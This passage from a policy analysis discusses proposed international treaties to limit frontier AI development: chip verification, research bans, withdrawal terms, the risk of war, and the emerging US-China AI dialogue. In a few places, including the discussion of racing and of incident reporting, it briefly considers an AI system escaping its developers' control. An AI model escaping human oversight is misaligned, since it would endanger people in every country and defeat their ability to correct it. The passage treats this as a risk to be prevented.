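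The draft accepts much of the risk, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors may also be spies. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. Military data centres are the hardest case, because a government would have to show a rival either that the chips inside obeyed the rules or that there were none. If states refused to let inspectors in, satellite pictures and records of chip sales would provide weaker evidence.

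A model that already exists is even harder to control. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable disk, and training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A country could therefore show a rival that it was not training a forbidden model, but it could not show that it had destroyed one.

### Limits on research

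A fixed limit on training calculations becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need 10²² in about four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 H100s. The fastest fall in Barnett's range of estimates is sixtyfold each year, and at that rate the same hundredfold drop would take less than fourteen months.

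The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The ban would probably cover better training algorithms and ways of training one model across many small groups of chips. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on computing power alone would only postpone the problem. A single invention can also make the limit obsolete with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven.

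Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if several leading scientists disappeared from public life. These are reasonable ways to look for a secret laboratory staffed by people, but they would be much less useful if AI did most of the work, which is another reason the treaty would have to come before full automation.

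### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The draft agreement would therefore bar countries that don't join from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them, while members would get security and access to computing for permitted uses. This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

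If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project, which Barnett says could include military force in extreme cases. But a threat of force is credible only against weaker states. Neither Washington nor Beijing could safely bomb the other's data centres, so an agreement between them would have to depend on early detection and each side's ability to resume its own programme.

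The draft treaty lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke it openly might need only a short time to build a forbidden model. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that to a decade or more, but it would also end the ordinary use of AI, and the team judges that governments would not accept that.

### How an agreement would end

Countries would be more willing to sign if they knew when the limits would be lifted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that specified exactly when its purpose would be fulfilled. Their exit provisions mostly cover members that want to leave before then.

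Finke wants any condition for relaxing the limits to reflect the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to check and have worked before, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A date is easy to check but is unrelated to the danger. A panel of experts could judge the danger, but governments might reject its judgement, and companies with billions at stake would look for ways to satisfy the wording of any test it set. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances.

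A country withdrawing from the agreement would have to give four months' notice, compared with six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that is far behind but buys enough chips to roughly catch up with the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members could resume development before the newcomer was ready.

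The notice period would do less to protect members from each other. A member that already had the chips could prepare in secret, give notice and start training four months later, when its rival was only beginning to reorganise. Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, and that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, that penalty would be far too small to deter cheating.

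### How the chance to agree could disappear

Barnett asks whether governments could still limit AI if they decided to in a few years. He considers some obstacles reversible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, because leaders can change their minds. Better training methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips to many small owners falls in between. Nobody knows how far any of these trends can go before limits become impractical, so he advises governments to act early.

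His suggestions amount to much less than a halt. Governments could register large stocks of chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, and pay for better ways to monitor chips. The United States and China could tell each other where their main data centres are. A country that did this would give up little strategic position and keep the option of abstaining later.

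He would also use export controls on chip-making equipment to keep production in few countries. Controls on chips may work against that aim, because they give China a reason to make its own. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips Washington still let them buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, a chip treaty would need China's full cooperation inside its own factories.

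### Could a race lead to war?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race generally think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat or dominate every rival. But if Chinese leaders believe this too, they would expect permanent subordination if they lost, and so would have a strong motive to attack while they still could. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn of pre-emption and war.

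A rival could attack the leader's AI project without being certain that the project would succeed. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building, years before Iraq could have had a weapon. A frontier AI project depends on a few enormous, easy-to-find data centres, so it's an easier target than a submarine. But the United States, unlike Iraq, could retaliate seriously. A government would have to fear losing the race more than nuclear war before it fired missiles at data centres in Texas. Sabotage through computer networks or by agents inside a company is more likely, though it could also lead to a larger conflict.

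Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control. A government that thinks it is a few months ahead has little time for tests that might delay it by a year. This danger exists whoever wins, because a system that escaped control in China would threaten Americans as well. They also fear that the winning country's government, or a company, would become too powerful for the country's citizens to restrain. That would defeat the purpose of racing for a country that had done so to protect its democracy.

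How much weight a government gives these dangers depends on odds that nobody can calculate. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those answers are guesses by people who understand the technology. They justify taking the danger seriously, but two governments could read the same survey and disagree in good faith about whether to stop.

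### Is there a decisive advantage to lose?

Some critics doubt that a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others, which both the racers and Katzke and Futerman assume. Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months, which implies that nobody would stay ahead for long enough. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, the leader would also have to build sensors and weapons that could find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or stop their warheads. Building the factories and running the tests would take time even if the designs were perfect.

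If these critics are right, a country loses less by stopping than the racers fear. A rival also has less reason to launch a pre-emptive attack, which weakens one argument for a treaty, but the danger of losing control remains.

Past AI leads are no longer a safe guide to how long the next one will last, mainly because of automated research. Those leads have been short partly because companies sell their models, publish papers and lose staff to competitors. A developer that kept an automated researcher to itself would give its rivals much less to copy, though METR's evidence of a doubling does not show that its lead would become permanent.

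### The case against a limit

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear deterrence, objects that AI is a general-purpose input, not a weapon that inspectors can count. A missile has little use except as a weapon, but the same AI model may help a bank, a hospital and an air force, so a limit on it would affect the whole economy.

Counting chips answers only part of this objection. The draft treaty counts specialised chips rather than AI itself, and large groups of them are about as easy to count as warships were between the wars. But the danger posed by a given number of chips changes every year, whereas a warship's guns stayed the same size. The treaty can keep up only if its limits on research are effective, and these are the hardest part to verify. The institute's point about what countries would give up is also well founded. The draft's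 exemptions reduce the loss, but better general models would probably have improved medicine and industry in ways that no list of exemptions could anticipate.

The institute's paper also argues that slowing other countries down would favour China. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Under the agreement, the United States could no longer use that advantage to train ever larger models.

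Under a treaty that banned training larger models, America could still use its computing power to run existing ones. American companies would also keep their current models, which are months ahead of the Chinese ones, and China could not overtake them by training bigger ones. Chinese leaders might reasonably complain that the treaty froze them in second place. Whether the treaty would favour China depends on what would have happened without it. America would lose by stopping if its lead would otherwise have grown, but might gain if China would otherwise have caught up. In either case, America would lose badly if China cheated without being caught, and secrecy is easier in a country with no free press or independent courts.

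Another objection is that a pause could be short, because AI itself may soon solve the problem of controlling more capable AI. The draft replies that early systems may be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. The evidence so far refutes neither view. METR measured faster gains in what models can do, but that does not imply faster progress in controlling them.

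Critics also fear that a government with the power to monitor chips and interview scientists would abuse it. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company might hand control of superintelligence to perhaps ten people. The comparison is fair only if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is neither close nor controllable, the surveillance would do harm without that benefit, so the treaty would need strict limits on what inspectors could ask and keep.

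### Steering without a cap

Governments could also try to influence how developers build advanced AI without setting an upper limit. Barnett mentions requiring certain safety techniques in training, or slowing particular kinds of research. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies have called for "pacing the frontier", as ThePrint reported before the September summit. A government could, for example, let companies train larger models but forbid them to hand AI research over to AI until they show that people can still supervise it.

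A country would lose less from such rules than from a cap, since its models would keep improving. The rules would therefore be easier to accept, and also easier to abandon if a rival seemed to be gaining. They would not be easier to check. Barnett thinks steering needs largely the same chip monitoring as a halt. It may need more, because an inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and time it used, but has to read the code to learn whether the developer used a safety technique properly. Keeping humans in charge of research would be even harder to confirm, since a person can approve an AI's experiments without understanding them.

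Steering is therefore most useful as a rule that a country adopts for its own safety. It may be worth adopting regardless of what the country's rivals do if it prevents a serious accident and causes a delay of only a few weeks. If the delay is a year, the country would again have to consider what its rivals will do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has accepted a limit on the general ability of its AI, but the United States and China have resumed official talks on AI. Their last official dialogue was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

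Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses the administration's term "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to artificial intelligence. The agreement does not limit what either country can build, though the American term could mislead a reader into thinking that the two had discussed stopping short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

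It also does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If an American laboratory lost control of a model inside its own network, it might regard this as a private matter, while Beijing might want to know at once. Without a definition, each government can decide afterwards that it had nothing to report.

Washington has been careful to keep the talks from becoming regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,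 an American think tank, told ThePrint that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

Bessent set modest aims for November, when he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such exchanges could be useful even to rivals, since a better test for dangerous abilities does not make anyone's model more capable. They would also resemble the early stage of the draft treaty, which starts with transparency and adds limits later.

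Little seems to have come of the dialogue so far. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, amid a quarrel over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent returned with an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither side has explained it. He did not announce any exchange of testing methods, and no account of a November session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. In an interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

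Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a permanent forum with regular meetings and a narrow subject. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. That forum has lasted, but China suspended it in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and meetings resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue could be just as vulnerable to political disputes, since it began inside the trade talks and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.
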